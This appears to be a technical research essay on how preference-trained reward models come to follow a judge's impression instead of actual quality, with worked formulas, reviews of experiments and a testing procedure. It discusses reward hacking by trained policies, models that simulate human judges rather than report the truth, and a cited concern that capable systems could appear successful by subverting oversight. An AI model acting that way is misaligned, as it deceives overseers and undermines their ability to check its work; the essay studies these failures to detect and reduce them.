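The weight on the impression overtakes the weight on the reading at a correlation of about 0.88, roughly where the impression becomes the better guide to quality. Accuracy on pairs like those in training keeps improving down the table, while accuracy after a reversal falls sharply. If the labels are Bradley-Terry choices instead, the ratio of the two weights is the same, again under a joint normal distribution.

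The `round(2.5)` pair has the same gaps of 2 and 1 as before. At ρ = 0.8, the correct answer scores higher on average, by 0.59 × 2 − 0.33 = 0.85. At ρ = 0.95, the confident wrong answer scores about 0.12 higher, although no label in the training data was wrong.

The fitting has worked correctly here. At ρ = 0.8, using the impression cuts the squared error from 0.20 to 0.15, and more data from the same source would only make the estimate of these weights more precise. The paper's argument about unlimited data is right on this point. Its Theorem 5.3 splits the loss in deployment into an estimation part, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part due to the shift in the spurious features, which doesn't. The split is sound whenever the best weights in training include some reliance. To a first approximation, the harm is that reliance multiplied by the change in the winners' average lead in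 looks, so the reliance does no damage while the correlation holds.

s² depends on the prompt as well as the network. A model that can work out Python's rounding rule can judge the quality of both answers almost perfectly. On a question about an obscure drug interaction, it may have little to judge by except tone and formatting. A flexible network can weigh its estimate of quality against the impression differently for each prompt, so it should rely on the impression mostly for questions whose answers it can't check.

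Thornley and colleagues are particularly concerned about apparent success as a spurious feature. For most of training, they argue, the best way to appear successful is to be helpful, harmless and honest. Once a system has enough freedom and ability, it can also appear successful by dishonest means, such as subverting oversight. Under the formula above, the weight on apparent success depends on how well the system can tell whether an action is honest and harmless. Harmlessness is probably harder to detect than apparent success, so their concern still applies despite the problem with the theorem.

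The formula also covers the reverse case, in which the labels follow the judge's impression and the learner measures the impression with error but quality exactly. The weight on quality is then ρs²/(1 + s² − ρ²), or 0.33 at ρ = 0.8 and s² = 0.25. Measuring quality more accurately therefore makes the learner rely less on the impression when labels follow quality, while measuring the impression more accurately makes it rely more on the impression when labels follow that instead.

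### Limits on the weights

Penalties on large weights have a similar effect. Training often includes weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. If the learner reads both features exactly but pays λ times the sum of the squared weights, correct labels give

$$w_Q = \frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_J = \frac{\lambda\,\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

At λ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, the weights are 0.66 on quality and 0.22 on the impression. Spreading the weight over two features that predict the same thing incurs a smaller penalty than putting a large weight on one. The penalty has the same effect on the weights as adding reading error of variance λ to both features.

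This may explain a puzzling simulation result in the same paper. Moya and colleagues generated labels from five causal features only, set the spurious correlation to 0.75, and reversed its sign at test time. Accuracy on the reversed data levelled off just below chance as the training set grew to 50,000 pairs. The reversal would not affect the accuracy of a learner with the ideal weights, which are zero for every spurious feature.

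But the researchers also capped the overall size of the weights at 1. When such a cap is tight, the learner does best by weighting each feature by how well it predicts the label on its own. If each of the five spurious features had a correlation of 0.75 with overall quality, they would together outweigh quality by 5 × 0.75², or 2.8, to 1 once the sign of that correlation flipped. Another possible cause is that the spurious features carried information about the labels themselves, including their random errors. The paper's main text describes these features as correlated with preferences, and they would carry this information if they had been generated from the labels.

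In the appendix's reward learning example, the weight on the spurious feature has a simpler cause. The example uses five items, and one spurious feature equals a causal feature on all of them. Here ρ = 1, so the data determine only the sum of the two weights, which is 0.1. Gradient descent from zero would split it into 0.05 and 0.05, and no amount of data could change that. Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply to this example because it requires an invertible Σ.

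### The neural-network experiment

For a harder test, the researchers trained a small neural network on labels from a Bradley-Terry judge that used a quality score q hidden from the network. The network's inputs were ten causal features, ten spurious features and one extra shortcut feature, all scrambled together by a fixed random network.

When trained without added ties, the network was about 70 percentage points more accurate when the spurious features agreed with quality than when they didn't. With the correlation reversed, it ranked about 25% of pairs correctly, and this accuracy stayed roughly flat as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

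Noise in the causal features explains much of this. Each causal feature is q plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so averaging all ten still leaves an error variance of 0.1. The shortcut has a multiplier of 6 and noise of 0.15. If it is 6q plus that noise, dividing by 6 leaves an error variance of 0.0006. The ten ordinary spurious features, correlated with q at 0.9, also measure q more accurately than the causal features do. A learner that combined all these features in the best linear way would take less than 1% of its estimate of q from the causal features.

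The features called causal are the network's worst evidence about quality, so it is unsurprising that the network relied on the other features and that sixty-four times as much data made no difference.

The explanation is incomplete, because the ideal linear learner would rank nearly every pair backwards after the reversal, and the network didn't. The scrambling step squashes large values, which probably blurred the shortcut, and random errors in the test labels would also raise the score. The shortcut's values are about four times as spread out as a causal feature's, so the experiment can't separate the effect of better information from the effect of a wider spread.

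### The hotel experiment

The same paper's language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Each example described a traveller's needs and two hotels, and the model had to choose one. A hotel's true utility depended on price, distance, star rating and the amenities that mattered to that traveller. Seven other attributes, including the building's age, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had no effect on utility but tracked it in training, with a correlation strength of 0.99. The labels always favoured the hotel with the higher utility.

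After one pass of DPO over 5,000 pairs, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on new pairs of the same kind. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the correlation was removed and to 64% when the correlation was reversed.

Noisy reading with s² = 0.25 predicts much worse results of 96%, 53% and 5%. The hotel model must have read utility far more accurately than that, which makes sense because the prices and distances are printed in the text. At ρ = 0.99, though, even a very small error causes reliance. Reliance can also arise without error, because a learner that stops early at this correlation splits its weight almost evenly between the two features, as it does with impression labels.

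| Source of the figures | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel experiment | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Two-feature model, reading error s² = 0.018 | 97% | 77% | 68% |
| Two-feature model, no reading error, training stopped at t = 3 | 98% | 76% | 65% |

Both explanations come close to the observed result, but they should be treated with caution because their predictions depend heavily on the values chosen for s² and t. With s² = 0.015, accuracy after the reversal would be 82%, and with s² = 0.02, it would be 52%. Stopping at t = 10 instead of 3 would also give 82%. The two-feature model can therefore reproduce the result but could hardly have predicted it. It also includes only one spurious attribute, while the hotels had seven. Training longer on more pairs would help distinguish the explanations. If accuracy under reversal rose steadily, the first run had ended too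 early, but if it levelled off below the training accuracy, the model's estimates of utility were inaccurate.

### Earlier evidence from simulated robots

The clearest earlier evidence comes from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, whose main experiment labelled pairs of robot movements using the true reward instead of an error-prone judge. The researchers generated movements of varying skill by mixing random actions into an expert's. A small network, whose inputs included everything the true reward depended on, learned a reward from 52,326 preferences. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

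| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on test pairs | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward scored the failing policy trained on it higher than the successful policy, so weak policy training didn't cause the failures.

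In the reaching task, the true reward depends on the arm's distance from the target and on effort. Joint speed is irrelevant, but it was slightly correlated with reward in the training data. The learned reward put a small positive weight on speed, and the resulting policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. When the researchers removed irrelevant features from the input, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Test accuracy also rose a little, which suggests the data contained some evidence that these features were irrelevant.

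With unlimited data, a learner with the right kind of model would have found and used that evidence. But the dataset was smaller than it sounds. 324 movements can form exactly 52,326 pairs, just as the 1,770 test pairs are all those that 60 movements can form. If the researchers built the training set the same way, the network had 324 independent examples from which to learn that speed doesn't matter.

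The feeding failure had a different cause, and removing irrelevant features didn't fix it. Most movements approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted the labels about as well as the absolute distance. The network learned to minimise the signed distance, which favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The proxy was a relevant feature used in the wrong way, a mistake that a model with one column for quality and one for impression can't represent.

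Two further experiments come closer to the case where quality is measured with error. In one, the researchers hid the food from the reward model but kept the labels the same. The policy's success rate at feeding fell from 97% to 4%. The reward model had put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and some on a joint angle and on parts of the robot's action irrelevant to the task. The reward model needed the missing information to learn what the labels were based on, but the policy could feed the patient without it, since a policy trained on the true reward without seeing the food succeeded 99% of the time.

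In the scratching task, the reward model had all the relevant measurements, but neither more data nor a larger network produced a working policy. Performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input recording whether a scratch had taken place. So a learner can misjudge quality because it fails to combine information it already has. The same is probably true of a language model judging a long proof or a large change to a program.

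*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) followed up this work with six grid-world tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a gap in a row of lava and reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. On runs that go straight to the goal and end there, calm water is a good sign of success, though the agent could calm the water by standing still anywhere. With few errors in the preferences, standard reward learning gave an average return of 8.7 over five random seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. The returns varied widely because the learned reward favoured the goal with some seeds and calm water with others.

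## Which of two correlated features a learner picks up

In the lava task, the labels didn't determine whether the learned reward would favour the goal or calm water, so the outcome varied with the random seed. Quality and the impression are similarly hard to distinguish from the labels when ρ is high. Relying on the wrong one then increases the training loss only slightly, and until training corrects the mistake, the weights depend largely on availability, meaning how readily a given learner picks up a feature, apart from how well the feature predicts the label.

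### What a difference in scale does

The simplest source of availability is the size of a feature's signal. Suppose a network's internal signal for quality varies three times as widely as its signal for the impression. The gradient on the quality signal's weight is then three times as large, and each unit of that weight moves the score three times as far. For the same error, the model's reliance on quality therefore grows nine times as fast as its reliance on the impression.

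Take the gradient-descent learner from before, with labels that follow the impression. Keep the overall speed of learning fixed and change only the relative size of the two signals. At a training time of 30, the weight on quality is:

| Correlation ρ | Quality signal three times as large | Equal signals | Impression signal three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
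| 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

All nine weights are approaching zero, and those at ρ = 0.8 are already close to it. At ρ = 0.99, the labels have had so little effect that the weight still depends heavily on the relative size of the signals, ranging from 0.09 to 0.80. With the larger quality signal, the weight halves about every 10 units of training time at ρ = 0.8 and about every 190 at ρ = 0.99.

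The same numbers apply with the roles reversed. If every label follows quality and the impression has the larger signal, the impression still has a weight of 0.80 at ρ = 0.99. So a high correlation favours whichever feature is more available, which helps the developers if that feature is quality and harms them if it is the impression.

### Predictivity against availability

This learner is linear, so the size of the signals stops mattering if training goes on long enough. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that nonlinear networks can keep a bias towards the more available feature.

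Their artificial datasets have two features per example, a core feature and a shortcut. A feature's predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign matches the label. The researchers placed both features in a 100-dimensional input and multiplied the shortcut by some factor to make it more available. In other experiments, they passed a feature through random nonlinear layers, so a network had to undo that transformation to use the feature.

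After training on 3,200 examples, each network classified a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. The researchers measured how closely its decisions followed the shortcut alone and subtracted how closely they followed the core feature alone. They then subtracted the same difference for the statistically best classifier, because some use of a shortcut is correct when it carries information about the label. The result is the shortcut bias, on a scale from −1 to 1.

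When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The bias grew with network depth and was larger with nonlinear units than with linear ones.

In one of the paper's standard settings, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.9 for the core feature, and was 64 times as large. The paper's formulas imply that the best classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut, and that the two features have a correlation of about 0.82 across the dataset. This correlation is close to the hurried judge's 0.8, so availability can override the labels even when ρ is well below 0.99. But a factor of 64 is large, and nobody knows what the corresponding factor is for tone and correctness in a language model.

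Hermann and colleagues also analyze very wide two-layer networks. Let a be a feature's size and μ the distance of its class averages from zero, in standard deviations. In a network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, the prediction is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. If the core feature has a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28), the network should be more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 (μ = 1.04) once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as large. A shortcut at 0.6 would have to be about five times as large. This comparison predicts the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size. The proof assumes little variation within each class and approximates the network's kernel, and the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative.

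The image experiments are easier to relate to text. In one, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape carried one of the features. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on its colour even when that colour was less predictive than the square's. Another experiment used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The researchers held the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and raised the background's. Accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell where they didn't, and both changes were larger than for the best classifier. Removing patches of the background, or removing its colour, improved accuracy on the mismatched images.

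A response's confident tone, length and formatting run through the whole text, like a background, while a wrong rounding rule may take up one word. If the analogy holds, the impression made by tone, length and formatting is often the more available feature. It might not hold, because one wrong word can greatly change a language model's representation of the text.

### Why some features are learned first

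Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain the same bias through the speed of learning. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, has an entry for every pair of examples that records how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. Its eigenvectors are patterns of output across the training set. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the error along pattern i shrinks as

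$$e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$$

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue. The equal-signal learner is a small example. What quality and the impression have in common has an eigenvalue of 1 + ρ, and the difference between them has an eigenvalue of 1 − ρ. The learner fits the common part first and takes much longer to find out which feature the labels follow.

Lim and colleagues study data that falls into clusters. In a biased dataset, most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label, and a few to clusters where it doesn't. For a linear network, patterns from large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

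These patterns can also keep more influence after training has finished. If the cluster averages are at right angles and have length 1, the final weight on a cluster with share π of the data is

$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2 + \pi}$$

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. Suppose a cluster that fits the shortcut holds 47.5% of the data and one that contradicts it holds 2.5%. With σ² = 0.25, the weight on the large cluster is about seven times the weight on the small one. With σ² = 0.001, the two are within 4% of each other. Noise in the inputs thus makes the majority pattern count for more, much as errors in reading quality do when the labels are correct, and unlimited data doesn't remove the effect.

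To measure availability in real networks, the researchers calculated how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel's leading patterns. They added a small patch to most handwritten digits of one class, and the availability of the "patch" label rose with the size of the patch and with how strongly the label correlated with the true one. A high ρ may therefore do harm in two ways, by leaving fewer examples that contradict the proxy and by making the proxy faster to learn. Part of the second effect could be automatic, though, because a patch label that agrees with the true label more often also lines up more closely with the same patterns as the true label.

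This measure isn't yet good enough to predict what a network will rely on. On Waterbirds with a squared-error loss, the gap in availability between the shortcut label and the true label was only 0.018 ± 0.008 after 1,000 training steps. The researchers also chose the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions on test images, so the match between the two doesn't independently confirm the measure. When they shrank the birds and trained a network from scratch, its predictions followed the background even though the background label had lower availability than the true label.

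### Language models trained on 10% and 90% spurious data

Shuieh and colleagues trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Besides DPO, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the preferred responses, and KTO, which trains it on responses marked as good or bad. The table shows accuracy, averaged over the three models, as the share of affected training data rose from 10% to 90%.

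| Task and pattern in the preferred responses | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, certain common words | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Arithmetic, answers only from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Questions on a document, a date in the answer | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Questions on a document, answers only from the last 70% of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
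| Questions on a document, always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |

DPO looks robust. Its average accuracy fell by no more than 3 percentage points on any of the nine patterns in the study, including three in instruction-following.

But DPO also trained the models much less, with one pass over the data at a learning rate of 0.000003, compared with three passes at 0.00002 for supervised fine-tuning. A model that has barely changed from its starting point will have learned few features of any kind, including spurious ones. A fair comparison would train models with each method until they had learned the intended task equally well.

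The tests also measure accuracy, not reliance on the pattern. A model could learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly, and it would score as robust. Accuracy fell most where the pattern replaced the right answer altogether, since a model that always replies "no answer" can't answer a question. Even the largest model fell from 47.2% to 7.0% in that case after supervised fine-tuning.

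The 10% and 90% figures are the shares of training pairs that contain the pattern, not values of ρ. Where the pattern occurs, it always marks the preferred response, so raising the share adds pairs that support the proxy but none that contradict it. The experiment supports the modest conclusion that a strong pattern in the labels needn't ruin a language model's accuracy after light training. It can't show which feature the model would follow when the two disagree.

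### The case that the learner will model the judge

Christiano and colleagues use the term "direct translator" for the honest reporter in the diamond example, and "human simulator" for the reporter that gives the answer a human would reach. A reward model resembles the direct translator if it scores actual quality, and the human simulator if it scores how good the output looks to the judge.

If every label is correct, whether the learner becomes a direct translator or a human simulator depends on which is easier to learn. The direct translator needs something like a dictionary from the system's concepts to human ones. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, and the size of that model doesn't depend on the system. When the system is small or uses human-like concepts, the dictionary is short and the translator is simpler. As the system's model of the world grows and becomes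 less like ours, the dictionary gets longer, and at some point the simulator becomes simpler. For example, if a system represented the world in terms of elementary particles, the dictionary would need a very long definition of how many people are in a room.

A simulator of the judge may become simpler much earlier if the system already contains a model of people. Christiano and colleagues expect a predictor that models human behaviour to share that model with the part that answers questions. A language model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice predicting what people find convincing, so it may need little extra machinery to simulate the judge.

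Favouring speed could favour the translator, because a simulator has to redo the human's reasoning for every question, while a translator can look up results the system has already computed. Christiano and colleagues considered a penalty on computation more promising than a penalty on complexity, but it stops working if the human's reasoning takes little computation to reproduce. Reproducing a judge's 30-second impression probably takes very little.

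All of this assumes perfect labels, and any mistake in them favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless discuss mistakes only in an appendix, because they see many promising ways to reduce them. They also expect that a training method that favoured the translator on perfect data would tolerate some errors. For example, a method that needed 10,000 labels could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

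Ordinary preference data is far from that. With ρ = 0.8, one random pair in five has the wrong label, which favours the simulator. Suppose a perfectly consistent judge labels 100,000 random pairs, with Q and J jointly normal. Even a translator with access to the quality of every response has to treat the judge's mistakes as random. By a rough calculation, it therefore needs about 0.6 bits per label, or about 62,000 bits in total, that the simulator does not need.

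So a learner that looked for the shortest description of the labels would choose the simulator unless describing the judge's habits took about 8 kilobytes more than describing quality. At ρ = 0.99, the margin is about 2 kilobytes. Describing a taste for confident answers should take well under 2 kilobytes. Neural networks don't search for the shortest description, but if training favours simple rules even roughly, this much data from a consistent judge would probably outweigh any initial advantage that quality had.

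### The case that the learner may recover quality

The calculation assumes that the simulator reads what impresses the judge without error, but a real learner may not. A pretrained model may represent the correctness of a Python answer clearly and only vaguely represent which mistakes a particular judge will miss. The formula for features read with error then puts weight on quality, even though the judge's impression determines the labels.

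The table below shows the effect at ρ = 0.8 for a learner that reads quality exactly and the impression with error variance s². It again assumes normal distributions, unlimited data and scores as labels.

| Error variance s² in reading the impression | Weight on quality | Random pairs ranked correctly | Judge's mistakes copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 83% | 60% |
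| 1 | 0.59 | 88% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.73 | 93% | 19% |

A learner that can't predict the judge's mistakes treats them as random error and averages them out, so it can end up considerably better than the judge who trained it. This only works if the mistakes are hard for that particular learner to predict, not just complicated in some general sense.

OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments, in which a weaker model labelled the training data for a stronger one, are the main evidence that this happens in language models. The researchers summarized each result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

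$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same student when it trains on correct labels. A share of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a share of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did no harm. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at roughly the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. The result for reward learning is discouraging, because reward models trained the same way on preference data usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

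The share of the gap recovered doesn't show where the student's remaining errors come from. Suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, the ceiling is 90%, and two students each reach 75%, so that both recover half the gap. One might agree with every correct label and copy 62.5% of the wrong ones, while the other might agree with 75% of the correct labels and copy 25% of the wrong ones. All of the first student's errors are then copied from the supervisor, whereas the second student errs equally often whether the supervisor is right or wrong. We can distinguish the two by how often they agree with the supervisor's wrong labels. By that measure, OpenAI's students were closer to the first, although larger students copied fewer mistakes.

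It is unclear whether the trend with size would continue with human judges, for a reason the researchers pointed out. A small model's mistakes may be haphazard and unfamiliar to a larger one, but human mistakes are common in the text that large models learn from. A larger model should therefore get better at predicting human mistakes as well as at judging quality. Scaling up the model would then reduce s² and move the model up the table's rows, towards the judge.

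Lim and colleagues showed that what a network has already learned can determine which of two features it relies on. They trained ResNet-18 to tell dogs from cats on photographs where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When trained from scratch, the network relied mostly on the shortcut, which was how dark the animal was. After pretraining on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes dogs and cats, it relied more on the kind of animal, and the true label had a higher availability than the shortcut label throughout training.

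This experiment shows that pretraining can prevent goal misgeneralization when the labels are correct. It didn't test what would happen if a judge had labeled the light-coloured cats as dogs. Pretraining also isn't reliable protection. The Waterbirds network was also pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, but it recognized 93% of waterbirds on water and only 47% of waterbirds on land.

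When the labels follow the impression, the case for the simulator and the case for recovering quality assume different things about how well the learner can predict what will impress the judge. If the judge has a simple, consistent taste, such as a preference for confidence or length, a large language model can almost certainly predict it, and the case for the simulator is much stronger. The case for recovering quality is strongest when judges' mistakes are scattered and depend on facts the model has no access to, such as which judge was tired or which one knew some Python.

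### An observation that would separate them

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals for getting AI systems to report what they know, describes two scenes that look identical on camera. In one, a diamond is safe, and in the other, someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. A human simulator has to give the same answer for both scenes because its answer depends only on what the human would see, while a direct translator gives different answers.

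For a reward model, the equivalent is a pair of responses that make the same impression on the judge but differ in quality. For example, two explanations of a library function might be equally confident and well written, but one contains an error that the judge can't detect in half a minute. A reward model that has learned to predict the judge's impression gives both about the same score, while one that has learned to assess quality scores the correct explanation higher.

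The two explanations might also score equally because the model lacks the information needed to identify the correct answer. The comparison is therefore informative only on questions that the underlying language model reliably answers correctly when asked directly. If the reward model built from it still scores the two explanations equally on those questions, the model had that information, but training on the judge's labels didn't make the score depend on it.

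One of the prize proposals suggests a finer version. A thief puts a screen in front of the camera, more quickly on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two frames and nobody watching could notice. The simulator reports a theft on every attempt until that one, then abruptly stops, while the translator reports a theft every time. With text, somebody could take an answer with a serious error and make the error steadily harder to spot but no less serious. If the score climbs back up just as judges stop noticing the error, the reward model is tracking what judges would think of the answer.

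The Alignment Research Center also explains why such a contrast makes a poor training target. If developers reward a system for giving different answers to scenes that look alike, it can earn the reward by varying its answers at random. Test pairs kept out of training avoid this problem because the reward model could not have adapted to them.

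## Measuring the correlation and testing a trained reward model

A test pair of equally convincing answers can show that a reward model has learned to follow the impression an answer makes, but not whether it learned this from wrong labels or correct ones. A team with a real dataset should therefore examine the labels before the model. In the procedure below, the team first relabels a sample to estimate ρ, then looks for features that predict the labels. It edits those features to see whether the model's score changes, and compares the model's accuracy when looks and quality agree with its accuracy when they don't.

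### Relabelling a sample

Draw 1,000 pairs at random and give them to a slower, better-informed judge who can't see the original labels. For code, this could be a programmer who runs it. For now, treat this judge's labels as actual quality. If the two sets of labels disagree on a share d of the pairs, the joint normal assumption gives

$$\rho = \cos(\pi d)$$

so 205 disagreements in 1,000 pairs mean a ρ of 0.80. With sampling error, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.84. A sample of 100 pairs would only narrow it down to between 0.63 and 0.92.

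The sample has to be random, because a team that picks pairs that look difficult will find more disagreements and underestimate ρ. Estimating ρ separately for each kind of prompt is also worthwhile if the budget allows, because ρ can be decent overall but very low on the questions that judges find hardest to check.

Random slips also lower the estimate. Suppose the hurried judge clicks the wrong button on 5% of pairs. The 205 disagreements then become about 235, and ρ appears to be 0.74. To correct for this, have the hurried judge label some pairs twice. A slip rate e makes the judge contradict their own earlier label on a share 2e(1 − e) of the repeats, or 9.5% here, and the corrected share of disagreements is

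$$d = \frac{d_{\text{observed}} - e}{1 - 2e}$$

### Finding the features that predict the labels

The next step is to list suspected features, such as length or a confident tone, and measure them in both responses of each pair. For each feature, we can then count how often the label favours the response with more of it, using only the pairs where the two responses differ.

Preferred and rejected responses can be close in length. In the human preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyzes, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. This gap of less than 2% gives little reason to worry about length in that dataset, although the averages can hide a preference for longer responses on some prompts and shorter ones on others.

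A larger gap isn't necessarily a bias, since longer answers may win because they contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that part of the correlation between length and reward reflects real information. The relabelled sample helps to separate this part from bias. Suppose the hurried judge favours the longer response on 60% of the 1,000 pairs and the careful judge on 52%. The difference of 8 percentage points is a fair first estimate of the hurried judge's bias towards length.

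Asking judges what they value is a poor way to choose which features to measure. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the most weight in what participants rewarded, but the survey of their priorities did not include it. In their own comments, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. These comments were linked to how much weight each person gave to length, while their stated priorities had no detectable link to it. Asking judges for open comments is therefore probably more useful than giving them a questionnaire about values.

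A team also cannot copy its list from another dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which presents a toolkit for measuring such preferences, compared three collections of human feedback. Judges in two of them favoured polite responses, but voters in the third, a general chatbot arena, did not.

### Changing one feature at a time

A feature can predict the labels without the model relying on it, so the third step edits the feature itself and leaves quality alone.

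For the `round(2.5)` question, we could write a confident and a hesitant version of both the correct and the incorrect answer. Suppose the reward model gives the correct answer 3.0 when confident and 1.8 when hesitant, and the incorrect one 2.2 and 1.0. Confidence then adds 1.2 points and correctness only 0.8, so the confident wrong answer scores 0.4 higher than the hesitant correct one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives the wrong answer a 60% chance of being preferred.

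Writing four versions of thousands of responses by hand is impractical, so researchers have language models do the rewriting, but the models also change other things. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to change only the opening, but it also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which makes it look as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points.

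Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the original feature, and compare the two rewrites. The second version of the review began with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also scored −5.6, so the difference is correctly zero. The method gives the right answer on average if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the feature's own. It is also cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 reviews.

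On several leading reward models, comparing the average scores of long and short responses produced much larger estimates of length's effect than double rewriting did. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of the simpler method.

*DynaCF* (2026) computes two figures per pair from tests of this kind. An editor removes surface features from the preferred response and leaves the rejected one alone. The first figure is how much the edit changes the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. The rejected response's score cancels out, so the figure directly measures the model's reliance on those features, but the formula takes the absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the lead grew or shrank. The second figure records whether the edited response scores below the rejected one. A team should count only pairs that the model ranked correctly before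 the edit, or it will mistake existing errors for ones the edit caused.

### Splitting the accuracy figure

The 1,000 relabelled pairs can test the model as a whole, as long as they are kept out of training. In 795 of them, the agreement pairs, the better response also looks better. The other 205 are disagreement pairs. The table shows how four reward models would score. The last two read quality with an error variance of 0.25, and the last one uses the weights derived earlier for correct labels, 0.59 on its reading of quality and 0.33 on the impression.

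| Reward model | Agreement pairs | Disagreement pairs | All pairs, careful labels | All pairs, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the impression (J) | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Follows actual quality (Q) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Reads quality with error, ignores the impression | 88% | 74% | 85% | 75% |
| Reads quality with error, also uses the impression | 95% | 60% | 87% | 83% |

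Measuring accuracy against the original labels gives a model credit for every labeling mistake it copies, so even the perfect model ranks third, behind both models that use the impression.

Careful labels alone don't solve the problem. Of the two imperfect models, the one that uses the impression has the higher overall accuracy, because agreement pairs outnumber disagreement pairs almost four to one. Only scoring the two kinds of pairs separately shows that its accuracy on disagreement pairs is 14 points lower than the other model's. With 205 disagreement pairs, that difference is about three standard errors, so it would be hard to attribute to chance.

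The third model also does worse on disagreement pairs, even though its scores don't depend on the impression. Disagreement pairs are closer in quality, with an average gap of 0.55 standard deviations against 1.28 for agreement pairs, so any model that measures quality imperfectly will get them wrong more often. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on the impression. Comparing pairs with similar gaps in quality is a better test, but it requires asking the careful judge how much better the winner is. Accuracy clearly below 50% on disagreement pairs is much stronger evidence, because a model that only measured quality badly would still be right at least half the time.

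### Label skew beside model reliance

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published measurement of both the labels and the models trained on them. It tests length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language processing.

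GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. As in the double-rewrite method, the two rewrites formed the test pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid crowdworkers, except for vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions needed expertise.

The researchers then scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a collection of preferences. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one response used a list, that response was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The paper reports that length, vagueness and sycophancy had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs.

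On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose the response with more structure 89.5% of the time, the longer one 60.1%, the vaguer one about 61% and the one with more jargon 47.5%. People chose the longer response 33.7% of the time and the one with more jargon 20.9%. They chose responses with lists about as often as the reward models did, and flattering responses slightly more often. When three commercial models were asked directly which response was better, they chose the flattering one roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

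The paper concludes that reward models magnify patterns in their training data. It reports an average correlation of 0.36 between the features and the models' choices, compared with −0.12 for people's choices, and calls the features nearly three times as predictive of the models. But the two correlations have opposite signs, and both come from the rewritten pairs, so neither describes the training labels.

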